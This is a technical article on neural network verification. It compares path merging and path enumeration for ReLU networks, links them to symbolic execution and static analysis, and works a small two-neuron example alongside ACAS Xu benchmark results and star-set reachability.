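# Path merging versus path enumeration in neural network verification

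## What are the paths of a ReLU network, and what are the ways to handle a branch?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a specified set, whereas testing can only sample that set. Many of its methods come from program verification, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats neural networks as programs. An analysis of a program with branches can follow each combination of branches separately, which is path enumeration, or join several combinations and analyse them together, which is path merging. The same choice arises for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind of artificial neuron, because each ReLU contains a two-way branch.

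Researchers often test verification methods on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of an early prototype made up of 45 networks, each with only 300 ReLUs. Each network takes in five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, and its outputs determine whether the advice is to turn or to carry on because the aircraft is clear of conflict. One property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

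### The network and the safety question

A feedforward network sends numbers through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer takes a list of numbers u and computes z = Wu + b, where training has fixed the weights W and the biases b. It then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each entry of z. Each entry is one neuron. The last layer usually skips the ReLU and outputs z.

In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) define the verification problem using a set I of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, both described by linear inequalities. An input in I that produces an output in U is a counterexample, and the property fails. If there is no such input, the network is safe on I. Because I normally contains infinitely many points, it is impossible to test them all.

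### Activation patterns as paths

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues translate a small network into program code, where the ReLU becomes a conditional that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Dynamic symbolic execution (DSE) explores a program's paths using symbols in place of concrete inputs. A neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern records which neurons are active, and it corresponds to a path through the program. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns.

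When the activation pattern is fixed, a ReLU network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. An active ReLU returns its input unchanged and an inactive one returns zero, so applying a layer's ReLUs is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer then computes D(Wu + b), which is affine in its input u, and chaining affine functions gives another affine function. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states as a theorem that, wherever a given pattern holds, the network equals Ax + c for some fixed matrix A and vector c.

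An input follows a pattern exactly when it satisfies one linear inequality per neuron, which requires the neuron's input to be positive or not, as the pattern specifies. Together, these inequalities are the path condition. Checking the property on a single pattern is therefore a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the inequalities contradict one another, no input follows the pattern, and the pattern is called infeasible.

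A network with two neurons illustrates this and serves as the running example. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1]. The neurons receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, the output is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square and cut it into four triangles, one for each activation pattern.

| z1 | z2 | Path condition | Output y | Largest y |
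|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 - x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | 2, for instance at (1, 0) |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 - x2 > 0 | x1 - x2 | 2, at (1, -1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property holds with half a unit to spare.

### Why many patterns never occur

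All four patterns are feasible here, which is unusual. Böing and colleagues give the simplest example of an infeasible pattern, in which one neuron multiplies a single input by w and another multiplies it by -w, so the two can never be active together. Adding a third neuron with input -x1 - x2 to the running example doubles the number of conceivable patterns to eight, but only four cover any area of the square. In tests on small networks, Böing and colleagues found that about 1% of patterns were feasible.

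Geometry helps limit the number of activation patterns a network can produce. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, the generalisation of a line to more dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, recall the classical count: m hyperplanes in general position cut d-dimensional space into C(m,0) + C(m,1) + ... + C(m,d) regions, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. The sum equals 2ᵐ only when m is no larger than d. ACAS Xu has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first hidden layer, so that layer can produce at most 2,369,936 full-dimensional regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or roughly 1.1 quadrillion, conceivable patterns.

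In deeper layers the hyperplanes bend wherever they cross those of earlier layers, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average over random weights and biases is much smaller. Under mild conditions, the expected number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most (T·N)ᵈ/d!, where N is the number of neurons, d the number of inputs and T a constant. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2 and changed little during training.

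This bound is still large for networks that take images as input, because its exponent is the number of inputs, which runs to hundreds for even a small image. When there are fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is again exponential in the number of neurons. One per cent of an exponentially growing number also grows exponentially.

### Stable and unstable neurons

A verifier can often rule out branches before analysing any pattern. Suppose it has computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's input, valid for every point of I. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through everywhere. If u ≤ 0, it returns zero everywhere. In both cases the neuron is stable and has no branch to analyse. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Both neurons of the running example are unstable, since z1 and z2 each range from -2 to 2. If the input set is shrunk to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [-0.25, 0.25],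 z1 and z2 both lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons become stable and a single pattern remains.

Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends partly on the input range the verifier computes. Loose bounds can make a neuron look unstable when its true input never changes sign. Instability also depends on how the network is constructed, even when the function stays the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, describes a benchmark generator called ReluSplitter. It rewrites a network to make some stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, so the property is harder to verify.

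### Three ways to handle a branch

For an unstable neuron with input z and output a, the verifier has three options.

A verifier can treat the two cases of an unstable neuron separately, assuming z ≤ 0 and a = 0 in one and z ≥ 0 and a = z in the other. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed branch, each remaining query is a linear program that is easy to solve and loses no precision. The only difficulty is the number of queries, which can reach 2ᵏ for k unstable neurons. If the verifier detects early that a combination of branches is infeasible, it can discard every pattern containing that combination.

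A verifier can also merge the cases exactly by writing "z ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z ≥ 0 and a = z" into one formula and giving it to a solver. This single query is exact because the formula records which value of a goes with which branch. But it is hard to solve, because the formula contains an "or" for every unstable neuron and the solver has to search through the combinations. Whether that search is faster than explicit enumeration depends on how well the solver prunes. Merging in program analysis also leaves fewer paths but produces harder formulas.

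The remaining option is an over-approximating merge, which replaces the two cases with one simpler set that contains both. The crudest version keeps only the range of a, from 0 to u, and discards how a depends on z. This leaves one query that takes little compute, but it loses precision because the simpler set also contains values that the network never produces. In the running example, each ReLU ranges over [0, 2], so adding the ranges gives y ≤ 4, which is too weak to prove the true property y ≤ 2.5.

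Böing and colleagues timed both approaches on their larger network, which had 38 ReLUs. Enumerating its feasible patterns took 15 hours, and checking one property on all of them then took under five and a half minutes. Using one exact merged formula for the whole network instead, the solver MathSAT checked the property in 43 minutes, while Z3, a popular general-purpose solver, took 5.9 days, about 200 times as long. The enumerated patterns can be reused for other properties of the same network, so at these rates enumeration would catch up with MathSAT after about two dozen properties, assuming that each took as long to check as the first. Böing and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and their own code very unoptimised, so the timings illustrate the trade-off but hardly settle which approach is faster.

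### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Keeping cases apart and merging them exactly both lead to complete verifiers, but an over-approximating merge on its own does not. Its proofs are sound, because if the enlarged set of outputs avoids U, so does the true set. But if the enlarged set touches U, the overlap may contain only values added by the over-approximation, so the result is inconclusive.

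An incomplete verifier has to be able to answer "unknown". Ladner and colleagues describe one such verifier, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition. It first searches for a counterexample, then computes over-approximating bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither step is conclusive. A complete verifier would go on to split cases or call an exact solver.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

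Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks, framed as deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

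To show that verification is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but they did not show that its coordinates can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which specifies the branch each neuron takes. Once the branches are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program.

The hardness proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, into a question about a network. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and the expression 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - x3) equals 1 exactly when at least one of three such inputs is 1. The network must also reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1, but the 2017 construction accepted some of them. The replacement expression, ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2, is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard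 for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Therefore, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on all networks unless P = NP, however it combines enumerating and merging. This doesn't determine how long any particular network takes to verify. By Sälzer and Lange's argument, the problem is polynomial if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a verifier can try the activation patterns one by one. Stable neurons add no branches, so only the number of unstable neurons needs to be bounded.

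Enumeration also takes only polynomial time if the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that enumerates the regions of a network with h hidden layers of width at most n and d inputs in time proportional to n^(h·d), up to a polynomial factor. It also proves that this is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. For ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, n^(h·d) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Yet Bak and colleagues verified all 180 instances of four standard ACAS Xu properties by enumeration, each in under ten minutes on a laptop, so these instances were evidently far from the worst case.

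Exact verification can be hard even when a network's weights don't line up exactly. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds a small random error to every weight and bias of an adversarially chosen network. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such perturbed networks, even those with only one hidden layer. Soltanalian states that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

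For those, the evidence has to come from measurement, and it is mixed. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances within the time limits, though the participants had voted on which benchmarks to include. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the same tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.32% on the easiest network to 14.33% on the hardest.

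## What does symbolic execution gain and lose by merging states?

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular inputs. Its developers had to choose between merging paths and enumerating them long before anyone verified a ReLU network, and they have since measured both approaches on thousands of real programs.

### Forking and path explosion

King (1976) set out the method in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*. If a program receives the symbols X and Y and computes a = X + Y, a holds the expression X + Y, and one run covers every pair of numbers. Later authors call the table of variables and their expressions the symbolic store.

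Different inputs can take different branches of an if statement, so the system also keeps a path condition, which starts as "true" and accumulates the assumptions made about the inputs during the run. When the run reaches a test q, the system checks whether the path condition already implies q or "not q". If it does, only one branch is possible and the run continues along it. Otherwise the run forks into two copies that proceed independently, one with q added to its path condition and the other with "not q" added.

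The forks form a tree. Each finished path is followed by at least one real input, and no input follows two paths, so the leaves divide up a program's inputs much as the feasible activation patterns divide up a network's. King's binary search procedure gave eleven leaves on an array of five symbolic elements, few enough to check by hand, but most programs have too many. A loop whose length depends on the input can make the tree infinite, and even without loops, twenty independent if statements in a row give over a million paths. This is usually called path explosion.

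King had already noticed that when a program refers to an array element A(i) and i is symbolic, the system can either treat each possible i as a separate case or store a conditional value such as "x if i = 1, otherwise y". King found neither option very satisfactory.

### One algorithm for both extremes

Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, wrote a generic algorithm that covers both approaches. It keeps a worklist of states, each made up of a program location, a path condition and a symbolic store. Three functions determine how it behaves:

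- *pickNext* chooses which state to run next.
- *follow* decides whether to take a branch, usually by asking a solver if the branch condition is compatible with the path condition.
- A similarity relation, written ~, decides whether to merge two states that have reached the same location.

An assignment updates the store, and a conditional jump produces up to two new states. At an assertion, the algorithm uses the solver to check whether any input satisfies the path condition and violates the assertion. If such an input exists, the program has a bug. After each step, the algorithm compares the new states with pending states at the same location and merges the pairs that satisfy ~.

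Suppose a program receives the input X in the variable x, then sets x to 0 if it is negative and to 5 otherwise. Its two paths end in the states (X < 0, x = 0) and (X ≥ 0, x = 5). To merge them, the algorithm joins the path conditions with "or", which here simplifies to "true", and writes the value of x as ite(X < 0, 0, 5). Here ite(c, p, q) means "if-then-else" and equals p when c holds and q when it doesn't. The merged state is (true, x = ite(X < 0, 0, 5)). This merge is exact. Merging a ReLU in the same way gives a = ite(z > 0, z, 0).

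If ~ never accepts a pair, the algorithm keeps every path separate, and *pickNext* can choose whichever state looks most promising. This is search-based symbolic execution, which test generators such as KLEE use. If ~ accepts every pair and *pickNext* finishes all the paths leading to a junction before going past it, the whole program ends up in one formula. Verification condition generators work this way, producing a formula that is valid only if the program is correct. So do bounded model checkers, which unroll loops up to a fixed limit and pass the result to a solver. Exact encodings of a neural network as one formula also belong in this group.

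Exact merging should not change the answer, since it only rearranges the formula that describes a set of paths. *A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding* (2026) proves this for the code transformations of Java Ranger, a path-merging tool, using a simplified version of Java. Merging can, however, make the analysis faster or slower.

### Why some merges are free and others are expensive

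Kuznetsov and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of echo, the Unix command that prints its arguments. If the first argument is "-n", echo leaves out the final newline. The variable arg is the number of the next argument to print, r records whether to print the newline, and i is the position within the current argument. With N arguments of up to L characters each, the program has Lᴺ + Lᴺ⁻¹ feasible paths, which is 11 billion for ten arguments of up to ten characters.

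Execution first forks at the test for "-n", condition C. If C holds, r becomes 0 and arg becomes 2; otherwise both stay at 1. Merging straight after this test gives arg = ite(C, 2, 1). On the next line, the loop checks whether arg is less than N + 1. In the separate states this is ordinary arithmetic, 2 < N + 1 or 1 < N + 1, but in the merged state it is ite(C, 2, 1) < N + 1, which needs a solver call. Worse, the inner loop looks up characters in argument number arg, so the solver must handle a memory access at an unknown address on every iteration. In the experiments, exploring all of echo's paths was significantly faster without this merge.

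The inner loop is a much better place to merge. It can stop after any of up to L characters, so each argument multiplies the number of states by L. But the states that leave it on the same pass of the outer loop differ only in i, and the program never reads that value again. Merging them makes no later query harder, and their path conditions simplify to the part they have in common. After the outer loop, two states remain instead of about Lᴺ.

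Those two states can also merge if the algorithm waits until the state without "-n" has printed its first argument. At that point, arg is 2 in both states and only r differs. The program reads r once, just before it ends, so merging is worthwhile: it makes one query harder but avoids running the loops twice.

*SseRex* (2026), a symbolic executor for smart contracts on the Solana blockchain, uses a similar opportunity to merge states. A contract first decodes a list of accounts, and each yes-or-no field in an account causes a fork. Ten accounts with three such fields each give 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. SseRex merges the states after each pass of the decoding loop, when they differ least.

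### Estimating whether a merge will pay

Merging everything is therefore risky. Hansen, Schachte and Sondergaard (2009) investigated joining states in *State Joining and Splitting for the Symbolic Execution of Binaries* because even simple programs can have trillions of paths. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, Hansen's implementation merged all states that shared a location, and total solving time rose on two of the three programs tested. The sample is tiny, but it shows that reducing the number of states need not reduce solving time.

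Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed a way to predict the outcome. Suppose each of two states would cause Q_t solver queries if explored separately, and each query costs one unit, for a total of 2Q_t. The merged state causes those Q_t queries only once. However, Q_ite of them now contain new ite expressions and cost ζ units each, where ζ is greater than 1. There are also Q_add extra queries, for tests like echo's loop condition that the separate states could settle by arithmetic. The merged cost is (Q_t - Q_ite) + ζ·Q_ite + Q_add, which is below 2Q_t exactly when

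(ζ - 1)·Q_ite + Q_add < Q_t.

The left side is the extra work that merging adds, and the right side is the number of queries it saves. If the states are identical, the left side is zero and merging halves the remaining work. Repeated halving can save an exponential amount of time.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the tool estimates them before execution with a technique called query count estimation. It scans the program and counts the later branches that depend on each variable, assuming each branch is feasible with a fixed probability β and loops of unknown length run κ times. A variable is "hot" if making it symbolic would add more than a fraction α of all later queries. Two states may merge only if every hot variable has the same value in both or is already symbolic in at least one.

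For echo, with β = 0.6, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, the estimated total at the outer loop is 2.92 queries, so the threshold is 1.46. Making arg symbolic would add 1.6 queries, and making r symbolic would add 1.32. Only arg exceeds the threshold and counts as hot, so the rule blocks the merge that would make arg symbolic and allows the one that would make r symbolic. A bad estimate slows the analysis but doesn't affect its correctness.

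The same criterion roughly shows how networks differ from programs like echo. When a verifier merges the two branches of a ReLU, Q_add is about zero, because the later neurons already have symbolic inputs and require solver queries anyway. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the later layers depends on the merged value, so Q_ite is about equal to Q_t and the criterion reduces to ζ < 2. The merge saves time only if the ite expressions make queries take less than twice as long. Networks have almost no counterpart to echo's discarded loop counter. The prototype that Kuznetsov and colleagues tested leaves out the ζ term, so it would perform every one of these merges, however much they slowed the solver.

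### Merging without dictating the search order

Merging also interferes with the search in test generation, where the goal is to reach new code quickly. To merge as much as possible, a tool has to finish every path to a junction before continuing past it. Suppose a program optionally computes a hash of a network packet before handling it. The path that skips the hash reaches the handling code almost at once, but a tool that always merges at the junction must first explore every path through the hash function.

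Dynamic state merging avoids most of this conflict. The tool keeps a short history of each state and normally lets the search strategy choose which state to run. But when one state resembles a recent ancestor of another, the tool runs the lagging state first until it catches up, then merges the two. If their paths diverge before then, it abandons the merge. In the experiments, the history covered eight basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and 69% of the states chosen to catch up were merged.

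Kuznetsov and colleagues added both techniques to KLEE and tested them on COREUTILS, a suite of Unix command-line tools totalling about 72,000 lines of code. Given an hour per tool, the merging version explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths than KLEE alone, but it explored fewer on 14 tools and crashed on five. The path counts are estimates, because an exact count would require checking the paths inside each merged state one at a time. Only an enormous error would cancel the largest gains.

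Those extra paths reached little new code. Dynamic merging gave about the same statement coverage (the share of program statements that the tests reach) as KLEE, while merging at every suitable junction gave consistently worse coverage. The time needed to explore all paths matters more for verification, because a proof can't leave any out. Merging at junctions, filtered by query count estimation, gave a speedup on the link tool that grew exponentially with input size, but no speedup on basename. Dynamic merging was about 15% slower than junction merging at exploring all paths.

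Merging can help even when it makes queries harder, as it does for the sleep tool. This tool adds up a list of numbers from the command line, and merging keeps the parsing down to one state instead of multiplying the states with each number. The sum becomes a complicated expression and the checks on it take longer, but there are far fewer of them. On the tools where merging performed worse, many queries contained ite expressions or path conditions with an "or", and they took longer than the corresponding separate queries combined.

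### Veritesting

*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) merged more aggressively, but only within limited regions of code. Its tool, MergePoint, runs one path at a time until it reaches a branch that depends on the input. It then maps the code ahead, stopping at system calls, function boundaries and jumps whose targets it can't determine. It encodes all paths through the mapped region in merged formulas, then resumes path-by-path execution at each exit.

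The demonstration program for veritesting counts how often the letter B occurs in a string of 100 characters and has a bug that appears when the count is exactly 75. Each character causes a fork, so the program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. Four other symbolic executors, including the state-merging prototype of Kuznetsov and colleagues, failed to find the bug within an hour. Veritesting found it and covered every path in 47 seconds.

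A broader test used 1,023 programs from a standard Debian Linux installation, with 30 minutes for each.

| | One path at a time | With veritesting |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 76 | 148 |
| Average code coverage | 34.71% | 40.02% |
| Share of time spent in the solver | 19% | 63% |
| Paths taking under one second | 56% | 21% |
| Timeouts | 1.2% | 6.4% |

Merging moved work from running paths to solving formulas, which was worthwhile on average. Coverage rose for 446 programs but fell for 206. Among programs where veritesting changed coverage by more than 5%, those that gained most spent 30% of their time in the solver, compared with 73% for those that lost most.

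The result also depended on how the tool stored its formulas. MergePoint uses hash-consing, which keeps a single copy of any repeated expression. In five-minute runs with hash-consing, veritesting reached 29.64% coverage and path-by-path execution reached 28.98%. Without hash-consing, veritesting reached 24.24% and path-by-path execution 26.82%. Comparisons of merging and enumeration therefore partly reflect how each is implemented, and the same caution applies to timings of network verifiers.

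### Shorter formulas for merged states

*State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish, Rinetzky and colleagues, 2023) addressed the size of the formulas. Consider a function that counts how many characters at the start of a buffer are the letter "a". If the buffer holds up to m characters, symbolic execution of the function ends in a number of states proportional to m, and ordinary merging writes the count as a chain of nested ite expressions of about that length. If the program passes the merged count to another call of the same function and the executor merges again, the formula grows with m².

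But the path conditions being merged are nearly identical. Each requires some number k of leading "a"s followed by a different character. Trabish and colleagues detect such patterns automatically and replace the whole list with one statement: character i is an "a" for every i from 1 to k, and character k + 1 is not. The merged count is then k.

Statements of the form "for every i" contain a quantifier and are often hard for solvers. Z3's general method was frequently slower on the new formulas than on the long ones, so Trabish and colleagues wrote a specialised procedure and used Z3 only when that procedure failed. They tested 146 functions and programs from seven code bases, with a limit of one hour each. On the libosip library, the new method was on average 7.18 times as fast as ordinary merging, among the cases where at least one method finished. However, one libosip function took 554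 seconds with the new method, compared with 20 seconds with ordinary merging, mostly because of nine queries that the specialised procedure could not solve.

The new method finished in 20 cases where plain forking, which never merges states, ran out of time. Plain forking finished in one case where the new method timed out. The new method was slower than plain forking in nine cases, and its average coverage was slightly lower on three of the code bases. Ordinary merging timed out before finding two bugs that both plain forking and the new method found. Trabish and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between merging and forking remains. The technique would be hard to apply to a trained network, whose weights don't follow a simple formula from one neuron to the next.

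More recent work has not settled the matter either. *SymFC* (2026), a symbolic executor for Haskell, always merges values, on the grounds that evaluating each symbolic branch separately would be slow. But the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still names constraint solving, which merging makes harder, as the main bottleneck.

### Joins that lose precision

Static analysers usually use a merge that takes less computation. In abstract interpretation, an analyser describes the values that can occur at each program point using a simple kind of set, such as one interval per variable. Where two branches meet, it applies a join, which returns a set of the same kind containing every value from both branches. This merge is over-approximating because the set may also contain values that occur in neither branch, and these can cause false alarms.

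*The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain* (Rival and Mauborgne, 2007) gives the example of a program that sets sgn to -1 if x is negative and to 1 otherwise, then divides x by sgn. The division is safe because sgn is never 0. But the smallest interval containing both [-1, -1] and [1, 1] is [-1, 1], which includes 0, so an interval analysis warns of a division by zero. More elaborate convex sets such as polyhedra don't help, because a convex set that contains two points also contains every point between them.

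One remedy is to allow unions of intervals, but the number of possible descriptions then grows exponentially. Another is to track whether numbers are odd or even, which works here only because -1 and 1 are both odd. Trace partitioning keeps separate descriptions according to the route the program took. The analyser records sgn = -1 for runs through one branch and sgn = 1 for runs through the other, then checks the division for each. It can join the two descriptions afterwards, and it still joins as usual everywhere else.

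The difficulty is choosing which paths to keep separate, since keeping all of them separate would be path enumeration. Mauborgne and Rival, in *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers*, had earlier described automatic procedures for making this choice, which they built into Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical C programs. A network verifier makes a similar choice when it selects neurons to split. *Forbench* (2026), a tool for testing hardware designs, leaves more of the choice to engineers, who can supply a condition for a given point in the test. The tool merges the states that reach that point after checking that each one satisfies the condition.

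*ESP* (Das, Lerner and Seigle, 2002) uses the property being checked to decide which program states to merge. It represents the property as a small state machine. For correct file handling, the machine's states are "not open", "open" and "error", and closing a file that isn't open leads to "error". Where branches meet, ESP merges two program states only if the machine is in the same state in both.

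The ESP paper's example comes from the C compiler gcc. The code opens a file if the variable dump is true, then sets x to 0 or 1 depending on an unrelated variable p, and finally closes the file if dump is true. Following every path gives four states before the final test. An ordinary join leaves one state, in which the file may or may not be open and the value of dump is unknown, so the analysis wrongly reports that the program might close an unopened file. ESP keeps two states, one in which the file is open and dump is true, and one in which the file isn't open and dump is false. It drops p and x because they don't affect whether the file is open.

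ESP runs in polynomial time because it keeps at most one state per machine state at each program point. Das and colleagues used it to prove that all 646 calls to the printing function fprintf in a 140,000-line version of gcc write to valid, open files. Checking each of the 15 output files took 70 seconds on average.

The rule can still discard information that matters later. Suppose a program sets flag to 1 if p is true and to 0 otherwise, then opens a file if p is true and closes it if flag is 1. Setting flag doesn't change the file's state, so ESP merges the two branches and loses the connection between p and flag. When it reaches the close, it treats flag being 1 while the file is unopened as possible, and it reports an error that cannot happen.

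## What does it cost to follow every activation pattern separately?

A verifier that never joins two branches can't lose information the way ESP does, but it has to process every feasible activation pattern. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such method, geometric path enumeration. The method sends a set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set in two whenever some of its inputs activate the neuron and others don't. The total computation is roughly the number of feasible patterns times the computation for each one.

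### Star sets

The method must store sets in a form that makes it fast to apply an affine map, find the range of one coordinate and cut along a hyperplane. A polytope stored as a list of linear inequalities is easy to cut, because a cut just adds an inequality. But nobody knows an efficient way to apply a general affine map to such a list in high dimensions.

A star set avoids this by storing the map and the inequalities separately. It consists of a centre c, a matrix G and a polytope P, and it contains every point x = c + Gα for which α lies in P. To store the input set I, the verifier sets c to 0, G to the identity matrix and P to I. α is then the network's input, and it keeps that meaning through to the output. A layer's affine map Wx + b changes c to Wc + b and G to WG, and leaves P unchanged.

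Now suppose the verifier wants only the points of the star that satisfy dx ≤ e, which is a half-space. Substituting c + Gα for x gives

(dG)α ≤ e - dc.

This is a linear inequality in α, so the verifier adds it to P and changes nothing else. The cut is exact because α satisfies the new inequality precisely when the point c + Gα lies in the half-space. Simpler sets don't allow exact cuts in this way. For example, a zonotope is an affine image of a box, so it is always symmetric about its centre and can't represent a triangle cut from a square.

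Star sets also stay small. P has as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of how wide its layers are, and each cut adds one inequality. For ACAS Xu, the linear programs have five variables and at most a few hundred inequalities. Tran and colleagues compared star sets with an earlier enumeration method that stored plain polytopes, running both on 90 processor cores. Star sets were more than 70 times as fast on average. The true ratio is higher because the older method often hit its one-hour limit.

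### From input set to output set

Bak and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop over a waiting list of stars, each with a note of how far through the network it has got:

1. At the start of a layer, apply the layer's weights and biases to the star.
2. For the next neuron, find the smallest and largest values of its input z over the star. This takes two linear programs.
3. If z is never negative, leave the star as it is. If z is never positive, project it to zero by zeroing the neuron's row in c and G.
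4. If z takes both signs, copy the star. Add z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other, project z to zero in the second copy, and put both on the waiting list.
5. After the last layer, use a linear program to check whether the star meets the unsafe set U. If it does, stop and report a counterexample.

In the running example, the first star is the square with α1 and α2 between -1 and 1. The affine map gives z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 - α2. Since z1 ranges from -2 to 2, the star splits. One copy gains the inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 0. The other gains α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and its first coordinate becomes zero. In both copies z2 still ranges from -2 to 2, so each splits again. The four resulting stars match the four rows of the earlier table, and none of their outputs exceeds 2.5, so the property holds. The proof takes ten linear programs: two for the first neuron, four for the second and four for the output.

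The verifier skips infeasible patterns without any special treatment. The third neuron from earlier has input -x1 - x2. After the split on z1, this input ranges from -2 to 0 in one copy and from 0 to 2 in the other, so neither copy splits on it and the verifier never creates the four extra patterns. This improved on some earlier work. *SyReNN* (2021), which describes another exact tool, reports that one previous method listed all 2ⁿ sign combinations at each layer, whether or not any input produced them.

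### Making each pattern cheaper

In 2020, Bak and colleagues improved the procedure step by step and timed each version on the 180 ACAS Xu instances, with ten minutes per instance on a laptop. Their baseline searched breadth-first, taking all the stars through one layer at a time, and solved about 90 instances. Depth-first search, which follows one star to the output before going back for the others, solved about 120. The gain came mostly from unsafe instances, where depth-first search can stop at the first violation. On safe instances both searches must visit every star and take similar time, though depth-first search needs less memory.

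Most of the other improvements reduce the number of linear programs in the sign test. In one, the verifier stores a concrete point from inside each star. If z is positive at that point, the verifier only has to compute the lower bound of z, which takes one linear program instead of two. If the bound is negative, z takes both signs; otherwise, the neuron is active throughout the star.

Another improvement often avoids linear programs entirely. Alongside each star, the verifier keeps a zonotope that contains it. Finding the range of a coordinate over a zonotope takes only a sum. For z1 = α1 + α2 over the square, the verifier adds the absolute values of the two coefficients to get a range from -2 to 2. If the zonotope's range has only one sign, so does the star's. Otherwise, the verifier goes back to linear programs. With both the zonotope and the concrete point, the verifier solved about 145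 instances.

This prefilter is itself a merged analysis. A zonotope can't incorporate the inequality that a split adds, so in the basic version it still covers both sides of every earlier split. The verifier uses this over-approximation only to rule out impossible splits, never to decide whether the property holds, so imprecision can slow the verifier but the result stays exact.

After enough splits, however, the zonotope is too loose to rule out much. The remedy is to shrink its box after each cut. In the running example, the star with both neurons active covers the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, -1), so the range of α1 could shrink from [-1, 1] to [0, 1]. Finding this smaller range requires both inequalities, since either one alone still allows α1 = -1. One version of the contraction uses all the inequalities and solves two linear programs per input. A cruder version uses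 only the newest inequality and solves no linear programs. It would miss the contraction in this example, but it was faster on the benchmarks.

The verifier can also compute bounds for a whole layer before splitting on any of its neurons. A neuron that is stable in a star is stable in every piece of that star, so one test on the star can replace many tests on its pieces.

The table gives the run times in seconds on three instances. Each version adds one change to the version above it.

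| Version | Property 2, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 3, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 2, network 2-2 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | over 600 | 561 | over 600 |
| Depth-first | over 600 | 526 | 0.7 |
| Sign test by minimum and maximum | 404 | 232 | 0.7 |
| Concrete point | 159 | 116 | 0.7 |
| Zonotope | 165 | 80 | 0.7 |
| Bounds for whole layer | 128 | 58 | 0.7 |
| Cruder contraction | 46 | 58 | 0.7 |
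| 12 threads | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |

On the property 2 instance in the first column, the zonotope helped only after contraction tightened it. On the property 3 instance, it helped without contraction, and adding contraction gave no further improvement.

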